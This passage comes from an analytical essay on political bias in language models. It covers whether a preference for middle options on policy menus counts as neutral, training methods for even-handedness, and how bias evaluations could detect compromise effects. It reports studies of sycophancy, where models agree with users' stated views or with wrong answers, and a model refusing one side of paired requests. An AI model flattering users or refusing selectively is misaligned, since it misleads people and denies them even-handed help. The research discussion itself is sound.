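By the study's distance measure, the conservative asker moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive one. Part of the reason may be that models already close to Democrats on most questions have little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models seemed to treat the default questioner as someone who wanted a left-leaning answer. When asked to describe that person, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format.

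The shift is strong evidence that who is asking affects the answers, but it is less clear that guesses about the asker cause the usual left-wing lean. When the researchers presented the questioner as an "ordinary American", answers moved right by only 0.035 on their distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the lean came mostly from models inferring that the asker is a left-leaning academic, presenting an ordinary American instead should have moved the answers further, unless the models predict that ordinary Americans want much the same answers. The models' statements about what the asker wants may also be a poor guide to what determines their answers. And "As a conservative Republican" could work partly as an instruction to give a conservative answer, which Törnberg and Schimmel accept as part of the explanation.

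Post-training may strengthen this tendency without creating it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B comes to agree with an opinion in the prompt. It measured the influence of individual attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. After instruction tuning, the most influential heads in the earlier layers had more than twice the effect they had before, while those in the later layers had almost the same effect. The experiment covers only opinions that the user states outright, so it doesn't show how a model responds when it has to guess the user's views.

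A fixed preference for the middle can't explain the audit results. A model that always chose the middle option would give Republicans and Democrats the same answers, but the conservative introduction lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points. The answers to at least that share of the questions depended on who was asking.

A model that guesses what the asker wants could still appear to prefer the middle. It might take a menu that runs up to $22 as a sign that the asker wants a higher wage, and so choose $17 from that menu and $12 from the lower one. Describing the same asker before both menus would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model then gives the same wage both times, it was probably using the menu to guess what the asker wanted.

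## Is the middle option a neutral answer, and what should neutrality training reward?

Before training a model not to favour the middle option, a developer would have to decide that favouring it is a fault. A reasonable argument that it isn't is that a model that has to name a minimum wage for a stranger has no information about what the stranger wants, and only the middle option is sure not to be very far from it.

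### Keeping the largest disagreement small

Number the options on a menu from 1 to n, and call the user's favourite option u. If the model picks option a, the two are |a − u| steps apart. The model doesn't know u, but it can still work out the worst case:

largest possible disagreement = the larger of (a − 1) and (n − a)

The largest possible distance from option a to a user's favourite is smallest when a is (n + 1)/2, the middle option. On a five-option menu, the middle is at most 2 steps from anyone's favourite, the options beside it are at most 3 steps away, and the ends are at most 4. If half of all users favour option 1 and half favour option 5, option 3 is nobody's favourite but is still within 2 steps of everyone's.

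Another idea of neutrality is to pick at random. In its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives an example in which a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin. On a five-option menu, a random pick is on average 2 steps from a user at either end, 1.4 from a user one step from an end, and 1.2 from a user in the middle. The middle option is 2, 1 and 0 steps from the same users, so nobody does worse with it on average. But the middle option only ever gives users in the middle their favourite, while a random pick gives every user a one-in-five chance of theirs and is unlikely to be mistaken for an opinion.

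A model that knows something about its users can aim at other targets. The table applies three of them to the Civiqs wage poll described earlier, leaving out voters who were unsure:

| Answer | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement | Voters who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.10, the middle option | 1.20 steps | 2 steps | 19% |
| $15, the median voter's choice | 0.99 steps | 3 steps | 27% |
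| More than $15, the most popular choice | 1.31 steps | 4 steps | 34% |

The middle option, $10.10, does better than $15 only when the measure is the largest disagreement with any voter. The voters 3 steps from $15 are those who want less than $7.25, about 6% of the people with a view. Choosing $10.10 brings the answer closer to them but moves it further from a much larger group on the other side.

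### What the guarantee depends on

The 2 steps are counted on a list that someone else wrote. If the list is $7.25, $8.50, $10, $15 and $22, the middle option, $10, is 2 steps from either end but $12 below the top wage. The $15 option has the smallest maximum disagreement in dollars, because it is at most $7.75 from any other option. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who wants $30, because that wage isn't on the list.

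Whoever writes the options can also exploit a model that always picks the middle one. If the choice is between $12 and $17, adding a $22 option makes the model recommend $17, while adding a $7.25 option instead makes it recommend $12.

A defender of the middle could reply that the model should fix the range in advance, using real proposals. This would stop the menu's writer from choosing the answer, but the model would no longer be choosing the middle option on the menu, and it would have to decide which proposals count. If the range runs from the current $7.25 to the $25 in Senator Wyden's bill, its centre is about $16, and the closest option on both menus is $17. If the highest proposal it counts is the $17 in Senator Sanders's bill, the centre falls to about $12.

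The argument also holds only if people dislike an option more the further it is from their favourite. That is plausible for wages but not for every issue. A voter might accept a fully public health system or a fully private one, but think a mixture of the two is the worst choice.

On some questions, protecting the most distant user is the wrong aim. For example, a list of policies on slavery that runs from full abolition to full legality has a middle option, but a model shouldn't favor it. OpenAI tells its models not to take a stance on most moral questions, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

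Another objection is that the middle option is a policy like any other. A $12 minimum wage has supporters and opponents, and some people gain from it while others lose. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) calls a centrist position "an ideology in its own right", as a caveat to its method of sorting training texts, which counts both centrist and non-political texts as neutral. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to $7.25 and $17. It is a reason not to describe the middle option as neutral, and perhaps a reason not to pick anything, but it doesn't show that a model forced to pick should choose $7.25 or $17 instead.

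### Do moderates want the middle?

Another defence of the middle option is that it represents the many people who call themselves moderate. The evidence for this is mixed. The firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party in their own words, then used a language model to sort the answers. Morris (2026) reports in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation* that 30% described a left-wing party, 25% a right-wing one, 21% a party focused on affordability, 17% a party opposed to the political system and only 7% a moderate one. Among people who called themselves moderates, 8% described a moderate party.

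But this measures what people bring up without prompting. Someone who writes that a party should bring prices down may still prefer $12 to both $7.25 and $17. Morris also discusses an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which candidates gained one or two percentage points by moving to the middle on issues. Morris, who argues against moderation as a campaign strategy, stresses that the gain was small even though voters had complete information. But even a small gain doesn't suggest that voters dislike middle positions.

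Surveys with fixed questions give different results. *Common left-right political scale masks anti-establishment views at the center* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Edward Clarke and colleagues of people who placed themselves at the midpoint of a left–right scale. The researchers grouped them by their views on immigration, trust in politicians and similar subjects. In the American sample of 1,818, about 71% also held moderate views on the issues. Another 19% distrusted the establishment and were concerned about immigration, and 10% were mainly convinced that the government was corrupt.

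The 652 Australians were more divided. The two groups the researchers labelled centrist made up only 38% of those at the midpoint. The largest group, at 32%, strongly distrusted politicians and opposed immigration. Another 29% held left-wing views on income equality and right-wing views on immigration. Clarke warns that the labels are the researchers' interpretations.

The American figures of 8% and 71% are compatible because the first counts people who ask for a moderate party and the second counts people whose answers to set questions look moderate. A policy menu is a set question, so the 71% figure is probably the better guide to it. But people who call themselves moderate differ enough that a model shouldn't assume such a user wants the middle option on any particular menu.

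The evidence about moderates counts only against the claim that people want the middle. It doesn't affect the argument about the largest disagreement, which never assumed that users were in the middle. For example, one of the Australians with mixed views favours the left-most of five options on income and the right-most of five on immigration. A model that picks the middle both times is 2 steps off on each question. A model that picks the left-most option both times is exactly right on income and 4 steps off on immigration. Both models are 4 steps off in total, but the one that picks the middle is never more than 2 steps off on a single question.

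### Other ways to answer

In conversation, a model can usually do something other than pick an option from the menu, and each alternative handles the overlapping wage menus differently.

A model can decline to choose. It then gives the same response to both menus, so the menu's writer gains nothing by changing the options, but the user learns nothing either. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda", on the grounds that silence endorses the status quo. A model can avoid that charge by discussing the options without choosing one.

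Neutral answers usually set out the case for each option, and users seem to like them. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports an experiment by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the models that wrote them.

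This is good evidence that neutral wording builds trust, at least with the models of early 2025, but it isn't evidence for the middle option. The neutral answer Harrison describes, on whether to keep the death penalty, contained strong arguments from both sides and a statement that Americans disagree, but no compromise such as keeping the penalty for fewer crimes. People may not trust a model more for telling them to support $12. Hall also warns that users may see an accurate answer as slanted, and that neutrality can reinforce current policy.

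The list of options still has some influence when a model sets out the case for each one. If the list contains $7.25, $12, $15, $17 and $20, a model that writes one paragraph per option gives four paragraphs to raising the wage and one to keeping it at $7.25. OpenAI avoids this in its rules by telling models to allocate attention according to how widely people accept a position and how well the evidence supports it. That requires judgements that people will dispute.

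A model can also choose by a stated criterion. Suppose the median hourly wage is $28 and the criterion is that the minimum wage should be half the median. The target is $14, and the nearest option is $12 on both menus. If the criterion is 60% of the median, the target is $16.80 and the nearest option is $17 on both. The criterion determines which wage the model picks, so this method is no more neutral than picking a wage directly. But the user can see the criterion and replace it, which they can't do when a model picks $12 without explanation.

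Finally, a model can choose an option and explain how the menu affected its choice. For example, it could explain that it picked $17 as a compromise between $12 and $22 and would have picked $12 from a menu of lower options. This is easy to do and makes the recommendation much less misleading, but the explanation has to be accurate, and in earlier experiments models described themselves as neutral while their choices shifted. Giving the model both menus and showing the user both answers would be more reliable than asking the model to predict its answers.

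The middle option is easiest to defend when a model must choose one option on somebody's behalf with no information about that person and no room to explain or ask questions. Many tests of political bias work this way, but few of the conversations in which people ask chatbots about policy do.

### What OpenAI and the US government ask for

OpenAI's 2025 rules are mostly about conversations. By default, models should give relevant context on contested moral questions, describe significant views fairly and present the strongest arguments for each. If a user asks for an argument for one position, models should generally write it. The section on objectivity has no rule for ranked lists of policies. The closest thing is the coin flip, which concerns a debate with two sides.

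OpenAI has since changed the document several times. Its *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and models' limits, and mention no change to the rules on objectivity. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". So the general approach to contested questions probably survived, though details such as the coin flip may have changed.

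The public seems to accept the general approach more readily than some of its applications. OpenAI compared people's rankings of possible answers with rankings by a model applying the Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity, but political content was one of the areas where the rankings differed.

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 set two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan, and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

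The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned these principles into contract terms. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must obtain a model's usage policy, a summary of its training and testing, guidance for users and a way to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts, and for the model's standing instructions for handling contradictory or disputed information. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

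The memo doesn't mention middle options, and its principles don't clearly settle whether a model may favour them. A vendor could defend the habit as nonpartisan because it serves neither party, but an agency could object that it favours centrist policies. If the habit is an accident of training, the memo's ban on deliberately built-in judgements may not cover it. A vendor that built it in deliberately would be safer telling users, because the ban exempts judgements they can readily see.

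Agencies may not find out about such a habit, because a tendency that the model picked up in training would not appear in the standing instructions the way an explicit instruction to choose the middle would. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models, and a vendor has little reason to run a test that nobody has requested.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

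*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) presents a method aimed at slanted writing rather than slanted choices. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but refused a parallel request about Islam. Neither response states a political position, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing them.

They measured this with 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism. A judge model compared the rhetoric of the two responses in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective quotation, and scored how alike they were. It also scored how helpful each response was. Both scores are necessary because a model can do well on rhetoric alone by hedging everything, and on helpfulness alone by writing propaganda for whoever asks.

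The training works as follows:

- For each topic, another model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning response, which serve as anchors.
- The model in training, Qwen3-14B, writes its own response.
- A judge places that response on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right anchor). The reward is highest at 3.
- The judge also scores helpfulness, and the training multiplies the two rewards. A balanced answer that sits on the fence earns little, and a broken one earns nothing.
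- On a separate set of prompts, the model earns its reward for helpfulness alone.

Training used only about 500 prompts of each kind. Phan and colleagues then tested the result with a different judge, GPT-5.5:

| Model | Consistent rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
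| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model beat much larger ones, but it had been trained on a task very close to the test, and they hadn't. Its score on Anthropic's paired-prompts test, which uses different wording, rose from 82% to 98%, which is better evidence that the training carries over. Instructions alone did less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instruction on even-handedness, the models' rhetoric became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

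Training rewards responses in the middle of the 1-to-5 scale, but that middle depends on the left and right anchors, which another model wrote. If the left anchor is mild and the right anchor is strident, a response halfway between them leans right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any such asymmetry. They audited the anchors for it but have not tried anchors written by people.

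A model that chose the middle option only when picking from a list could still get a perfect score in this training, because the training has the model write texts and never asks it to pick from a list of three or more policies. A model that also favored the middle in its writing would do worse when asked to make the case for a $22 minimum wage, because it would unhelpfully argue for $17 instead. But on the prompts that reward balance, a well-argued case for $17 might score well because it falls between an anchor defending $7.25 and one defending $22. The penalty for fence-sitting wouldn't apply, since the text would argue firmly for a compromise.

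Phan and colleagues report that the training made the model's preferences among American policy proposals more centrist, though they also describe the model as staying within its earlier range, so the shift was probably small. Their method, borrowed from Mazeika and colleagues, has the model choose between two outcomes, so it can't show whether the model favours the middle of a longer list. Phan and colleagues also say that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position, and suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate before recommending a policy.

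### Training on biased examples with honest labels

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that the examples or ratings used in training are biased. It proposes telling the model, for each example, what kind of evaluator to satisfy. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, in the hope that the model will adjust its answers to suit.

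To test this, they created 3,240 pairs of prompts about political subjects. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an article from one of four editorial perspectives: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these articles in three ways, with no label, with the correct label and with shuffled labels. They then gave the labelled model a label it had never seen, "UNBIASED", and tested all the versions on 1,350 new pairs:

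| Version of the model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No label in training | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No training on the articles | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Shuffled labels didn't help, so the gain of about 15 points came from what the labels meant. But the last row shows that correct labels undid only part of the damage from the slanted articles. A developer who could leave those articles out would get a more even-handed model, though it would also refuse more often. The method is for cases where unbiased examples aren't available. Harris and colleagues also treat the figures as only indicative, because a Claude model graded the results of training on another Claude model's writing.

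A smaller experiment in the same paper concerns models that tell people what they want to hear. The researchers trained a model to check simple sums but partly rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Labels describing how easily the evaluator was swayed cut the model's agreement with wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6% on average. In three of the nine training runs, however, the model kept its original habit of agreeing, so the method isn't dependable yet.

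A model that always took the middle position would do badly during training, because the objective is to imitate the article that goes with each label, and half of those articles are strongly partisan. The effect of the new "UNBIASED" label is less clear. The four perspectives form an ordered menu with no middle option, and the label could lead the model to write from the missing centrist perspective. It could equally lead the model to serve progressive and conservative requests with the same care. Either might count as even-handed, but most people would want only the second from a writing assistant. As with Phan and colleagues' method, nothing in the training requires the model to choose the same wage from two different menus.

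### A reward for choosing from menus

A developer could add that requirement to the training reward. The model would see both of the overlapping wage menus, and its reward would fall as its odds of choosing $12 over $17 differed more between them. A model that always chose the middle option would get the lowest possible reward.

But a model that always chose $17 would get full marks, as would one that always chose $12. A model that is consistent in this way isn't swayed by the menu, but it can still have a firm political preference. Rewarding consistency might even create one, because a model can easily become consistent by settling on one wage. Adding a reward for picking left-wing and right-wing options equally often across many subjects wouldn't solve this, since a model could earn it by holding strong views that cancel out.

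A safer target is a task in which the user supplies the criterion. If the user wants the listed wage closest to half of a $28 median, the correct answer is $12 from both menus. A model that always takes the middle gets the lower menu right and the higher one wrong, and a model that favours $17 gets both wrong. Developers can check the answer without deciding what the minimum wage should be. When the user gives no criterion, training could reward explaining which wage different criteria would favour, and arguing well for any listed wage on request. This training would not settle which wage the model should pick when it has to name one with no criterion and no room to explain. In that case, keeping the largest disagreement small remains a reasonable rule, provided the user knows the model is following it.

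## How can a test of political even-handedness detect a preference for the middle?

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political bias by judging what the models write. Neither test changes a list of policy options to see whether the model's choice changes too. A model could therefore do well on both tests and still switch from a $12 minimum wage to a $17 one whenever someone adds a higher wage to the list.

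### Comparing paired requests

Anthropic released its test in November 2025. A tester gives a model two versions of a request, one from the left and one from the right, and compares the responses. For the minimum wage, one request might be for an editorial supporting a raise to $22 and the other for an editorial supporting keeping it at $7.25. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the score partly reflects how well a model engages with opposing perspectives, and the test also counts refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

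*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test and includes the instructions for the judge model. The judge sees both requests and both responses, then decides whether the model was more willing to help one side. It also considers quality, such as whether each argument has specific evidence and would convince a reader. Declining both requests counts as even-handed. Two further scores, each from 1 to 5, measure how far a response complied with the request and how much it hedged through caveats, expressions of uncertainty and opposing arguments.

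Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on the company's own version of the test. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report Anthropic released with the model in June 2026, describes the model's performance on bias and integrity prompts as similar to that of earlier models.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. The judge rated 85.5% of 12,318 pairs even-handed, with rates from 69.2% for Cohere's Aya Expanse to 99.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mistral Large scored 98.8%, GPT-5.4 mini 83.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 81.2%. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Uneven treatment favoured the supporting side about 11 times as often as the opposing side. The supporting side is the one that backs whatever the prompt names, such as environmental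 policies, so it isn't always the left-wing side.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. On 2,419 pairs that three models graded, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%. A model with 95% from one judge may be no more even-handed than a model with 85% from another. Amayuelas and colleagues read 12 of the 258 pairs that Gemini marked as favouring the supporting side and GPT-5.4 mini marked as even. They agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of these pairs, the model being tested argued for one position as asked, but answered the opposing request with a balanced overview or rebutted each argument it listed.

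The test can detect a model that retreats to the middle for only one side. A model that retreats for both sides gives two similar responses, which the judge should mark as even-handed. The hedging score has the same limitation when researchers report it as a difference. On average, the 11 models hedged the opposing case by 0.43 points more than the supporting case, but a model that hedged both cases equally heavily would show a difference of zero. Reporting the average level of hedging as well would reveal such a model.

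Another measure in the study comes closer to locating a middle. The researchers asked each model for neutral passages and used a classifier to place them on a scale between the same model's passages for and against the topic. But they standardised the scores, so zero is the average neutral passage, not the halfway point between the two sides. The measure can therefore detect a shift in a model's neutral writing when the language changes, but not a preference for the centre.

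### Scoring answers to slanted questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in their wording. One of the neutral questions asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. A grader model looks for five faults:

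- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among older models, o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) had the worst scores. The GPT-5 models of October 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because people rarely ask slanted political questions.

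OpenAI chose written answers because multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of how people use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to judge a chatbot by a questionnaire alone, but written answers don't test how a model chooses from a list of options. A model that volunteered the opinion that the minimum wage should be $12 would lose points under the third fault. It would presumably lose about as many for volunteering $22, and the score wouldn't show which wage it had picked or whether the other options had influenced it.

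### Equal essays, different choices

Three models could each write equally good essays for a $7.25 minimum wage and a $22 one, hedge both equally and never refuse. All three would get full marks for even-handedness, even if, on the two overlapping wage menus, one always chose the middle option, another always chose $17 and the third always chose the highest wage.

One complaint about tests of written balance is that a model can present both sides every time and still choose the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose. The model that takes the highest wage does this. The model that takes the middle option has a different fault, which is that whoever writes the menu determines its answer, but its essays don't show this either. Adding more essays wouldn't help, because a compromise effect is a difference between choices from different menus, and an essay test has no menus.

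The two kinds of result diverged widely for Mistral Large. Its writing was among the most even-handed in the language study, yet it voted No on 83% of Barmettler's Swiss ballots. It also tended to answer survey questions near the midpoint in a study of European values. The developer may have updated the model between these tests, so the comparison is rough.

### Why an average of zero proves little

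Questionnaires do record choices, but researchers often reduce them to an average. Suppose a political questionnaire has ten items, each scored from −2 (strongly right-wing) to +2 (strongly left-wing). Very different sets of answers give the same average:

| Ten answers | Average | Average distance from 0 | Share of answers at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every time | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| +1 five times and −1 five times | 0 | 1 | 0% |
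| +2 five times and −2 five times | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Each of the five answers twice | 0 | 1.2 | 20% |

All four respondents look centrist if only their averages are reported. Reporting the average distance from zero separates the respondent who always answers 0 from the one with strong views on both sides. It doesn't do much to separate mild views from the evenly spread answers in the last row, which are roughly what random choice would produce. Repeating the questionnaire helps, because a random respondent's answers change between runs, while a respondent with mild views mostly gives the same ones.

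Another safeguard is to work out what a model with no views would score. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, did this in August 2026. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each, and compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Their measure of agreement on one question is

agreement = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / number of points on the scale

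This formula favours answers near the centre. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that picks the midpoint is 1.2 steps from them on average and scores 0.76, while a model that picks either end is 2 steps away and scores 0.60. A model could therefore appear to share people's values just because it picks the midpoint, which is never more than two steps from any answer.

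Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always answers at the centre of the scale. Because it has no views, if it agrees more with one group than another, that group probably gives milder answers. The imaginary model agreed with some groups more than others, but these differences didn't explain the study's main results, such as real models agreeing more with people who have more education.

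Another test was whether each model agreed less with people who gave more extreme answers. The relationship was strong for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, which suggests, according to the appendix, that these models favour middle answers. The main text names Opus 4.7 instead, so it isn't certain which Claude model has this tendency. Random answers would produce the same relationship, but they are an unlikely explanation here because Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77% of questions, and Mistral Large did so on 66%.

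Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Opus 4.6 also had the three highest agreement scores, between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.5. Some of that lead may be due to the formula giving central answers higher scores. Comparing each model's score with the imaginary model's would help show how much.

Any political questionnaire could include this baseline with almost no extra work. It works less well on scales without a midpoint. In the European study, 21 of the 47 questions had six answers, so the centre was 3.5, which no real respondent could choose. The baseline also applies to midpoint responses, not to choices from a menu of policies.

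### Adding one extreme at a time

A direct test offers two policies, such as minimum wages of $12 and $17, in three menus. The first menu has only those two options, the second adds $7.25, an extreme on the right, and the third adds $22, an extreme on the left. The test then compares the relative share of $17 across the menus, which is its share among answers of either $12 or $17.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to each menu, with these invented results:

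| Menu | $7.25 | $12 | $17 | $22 | Relative share of $17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 and $17 alone | – | 60% | 40% | – | 40% |
| With $7.25 added | 10% | 63% | 27% | – | 30% |
| With $22 added | – | 44% | 46% | 10% | 51% |

The model prefers $12 when the only options are $12 and $17. Adding $7.25 puts $12 in the middle and strengthens that preference, while adding $22 puts $17 in the middle and narrowly reverses it. The 21-point gap between the last two rows would be about nine times its standard error if the answers were independent.

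The two-option menu has no middle, so it shows whether each extreme had an effect of its own, and sometimes only one does. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, distinguishes a compromise effect, in which the middle option gains on both neighbours, from polarisation, in which it gains on only one. To tell them apart, the test also needs a menu with only $17 and $22. Suppose adding $12 to that menu doesn't help $17 against $22, but adding $22 to the original pair of $12 and $17 does help $17 against $12. The model may then be avoiding low wages more than it is avoiding extremes.

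If adding an option made the model less likely to choose the wage next to it, a tester who looked only for any change could also mistake this opposite pattern for a preference for the middle.

### Ruling out other explanations

The order of the options is the easiest thing to control. Three options can appear in six orders, and across all six, each wage appears on each line twice. A habit of choosing the second line, or the last (a recency effect), then adds equally to every wage's total. The tester should also replace letters with numbers or plain dashes, in case the model favours a label. Results for each order are worth publishing alongside the average, because a model that gives one answer in three orders and a different one in the rest looks undecided on average, even though its answer depends on the order.

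To distinguish a preference for the middle option from a preference for the status quo, the tester can invent a country and vary which wage is current law there. A model that prefers existing policy should choose that wage wherever it appears among the options. An invented country also makes it harder for the model to rely on what it has read about American wage bills.

The range of the menu is harder to deal with. Describing all the wages beforehand makes a model less likely to take the range as a hint. Another approach is to keep the ends of the menu fixed and split one side of it:

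- Lower side split: $7.25, $9, $12, $17, $22
- Upper side split: $7.25, $12, $17, $20, $22

The middle option is $12 on the first menu and $17 on the second, although both run from $7.25 to $22. A model that judges what is normal from the range should have the same preference between $12 and $17 on both menus, while a model that favours the middle position should switch from $12 to $17. If the tester merges the two highest wages on the second menu into "$20 or $22", four options remain and none is in the middle, so $17 should lose its advantage. A model might still take an extra option as a hint about where most proposals lie, which is a reason to describe every wage in advance here as well.

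The compromise is also harder to identify when policies have several attributes. Chernev gives the example of products with two ratings out of 100. On a menu of (60, 60), (70, 50) and (80, 40), the middle option is (70, 50), but people may see (60, 60) as the compromise because its ratings are balanced. In the main test of this idea, 360 students chose from menus of cordless phones, wines and sunscreens. The middle option got 44% of choices when no option was balanced, 21% when an option beside it was balanced and 59% when it was balanced itself.

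The consequences for measuring a compromise effect are serious. This table shows how the middle option's relative share changed when a third product joined the original two:

| Which option was balanced | Change in the middle option's relative share |
|---|---|
| None | +6.1 points |
| The added option | −12.3 points |
| One of the original two, now at an end | −8.8 points |
| The middle option | +9.3 points |

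When a balanced option was at one end of the menu, a positive effect became negative. A tester who didn't know about balance might conclude that people dislike the middle. In a follow-up experiment, one participant explained a choice with the words "because it's 50-50, you can't go wrong", which is a reason to choose a balanced option wherever it appears.

On a wage menu, the problem would arise only if the tester scored every wage out of 100 for its effects on workers and on employers. The model could then favour a wage that scored 60 on both, wherever it appeared on the menu. Testers can leave such scores out. If they need them, for instance to compare packages of policies, they can make the balanced package the middle option on some menus and an end option on others, and analyse the two sets of menus separately.

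Together, these checks give each explanation its own pattern. The two middle columns show what happens to the relative share of $17, compared with the two-option menu:

| Explanation | $7.25 added | $22 added | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the middle option | Falls | Rises | The preference switches between the two five-option menus |
| Has a fixed view of the two wages | No change | No change | The preference stays the same on every menu |
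| New option takes share from its neighbour | Rises | Falls | The wage next to the new option loses most |
| Follows a line or letter | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% | The answer changes with the order or labels |
| Prefers current policy | No change | No change | The answer follows whichever wage is current law |
| Takes the range as a hint | Falls | Rises | The effect disappears when the ends are fixed |
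| Prefers balanced options | Depends on the ratings | Depends on the ratings | The answer follows the balanced option |

The 50% figures assume that the tester has averaged over all printed orders of the options. A real model may also combine several of these tendencies, and the checks then show which ones matter. On some issues the relative share will be useless because the model almost always picks the added option, leaving too few answers for the other two. The tester should report those issues as missing data rather than as evidence that the menu had no effect.

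### Estimating a view and a pull together

A tester who finds a preference for the middle may still want to know the model's underlying view of the policies. Economists have had to solve a similar problem in measuring people's attitudes to risk. In *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) had 550 people choose between lotteries using price lists. A typical list compares a gamble with a series of sure amounts, and the point where someone switches from the gamble to the money indicates how cautious they are. But people tend to switch near the middle of the list. When the researchers changed which amounts were in the middle, their estimates of people's caution also changed.

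To measure both influences at once, they added a penalty to their statistical model that grew as the switching point moved away from the middle of the list, and estimated it along with each attitude to risk. The penalty was large enough to matter economically, and the corrected estimates of risk attitudes no longer depended on which amounts were in the middle.

The same idea works for a wage menu. Let v be how much the model prefers $17 to $12 on the merits, measured in log odds, and let λ be the penalty for each step away from the middle. The log odds of choosing $17 over $12 are then:

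- $12 and $17 alone: v
- with $7.25 added: v − λ
- with $22 added: v + λ

In the invented results above, the log odds of choosing $17 over $12 are ln(27/63) = −0.85 with $7.25 added and ln(46/44) = 0.04 with $22 added. Half their difference is λ = 0.45, so each step towards the middle multiplies a wage's odds by about 1.6. Their average is v = −0.40. With only two options, both wages are equally far from the centre, so the penalties cancel and v alone gives a 40% chance of choosing $17 over $12.

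That matches the 40% on the two-option menu, which the calculation did not use. If the two-option menu had given 60% instead, a single penalty for distance from the middle would not describe this model correctly, perhaps because only one of the extremes affected it. A menu with all four wages offers another check. It has no middle option, so the relative share of $17 should return to about 40%.

The two numbers also address the complaint about models that present both sides and always choose one. If the tester codes every issue so that a positive v means a preference for the more left-wing policy, the average of v measures the model's political lean and the average of λ measures its attraction to the middle. A model with λ near zero could still lean heavily to one side. Strong left-wing and right-wing preferences can cancel out in the average of v, so the tester should also publish the spread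 of v across issues.

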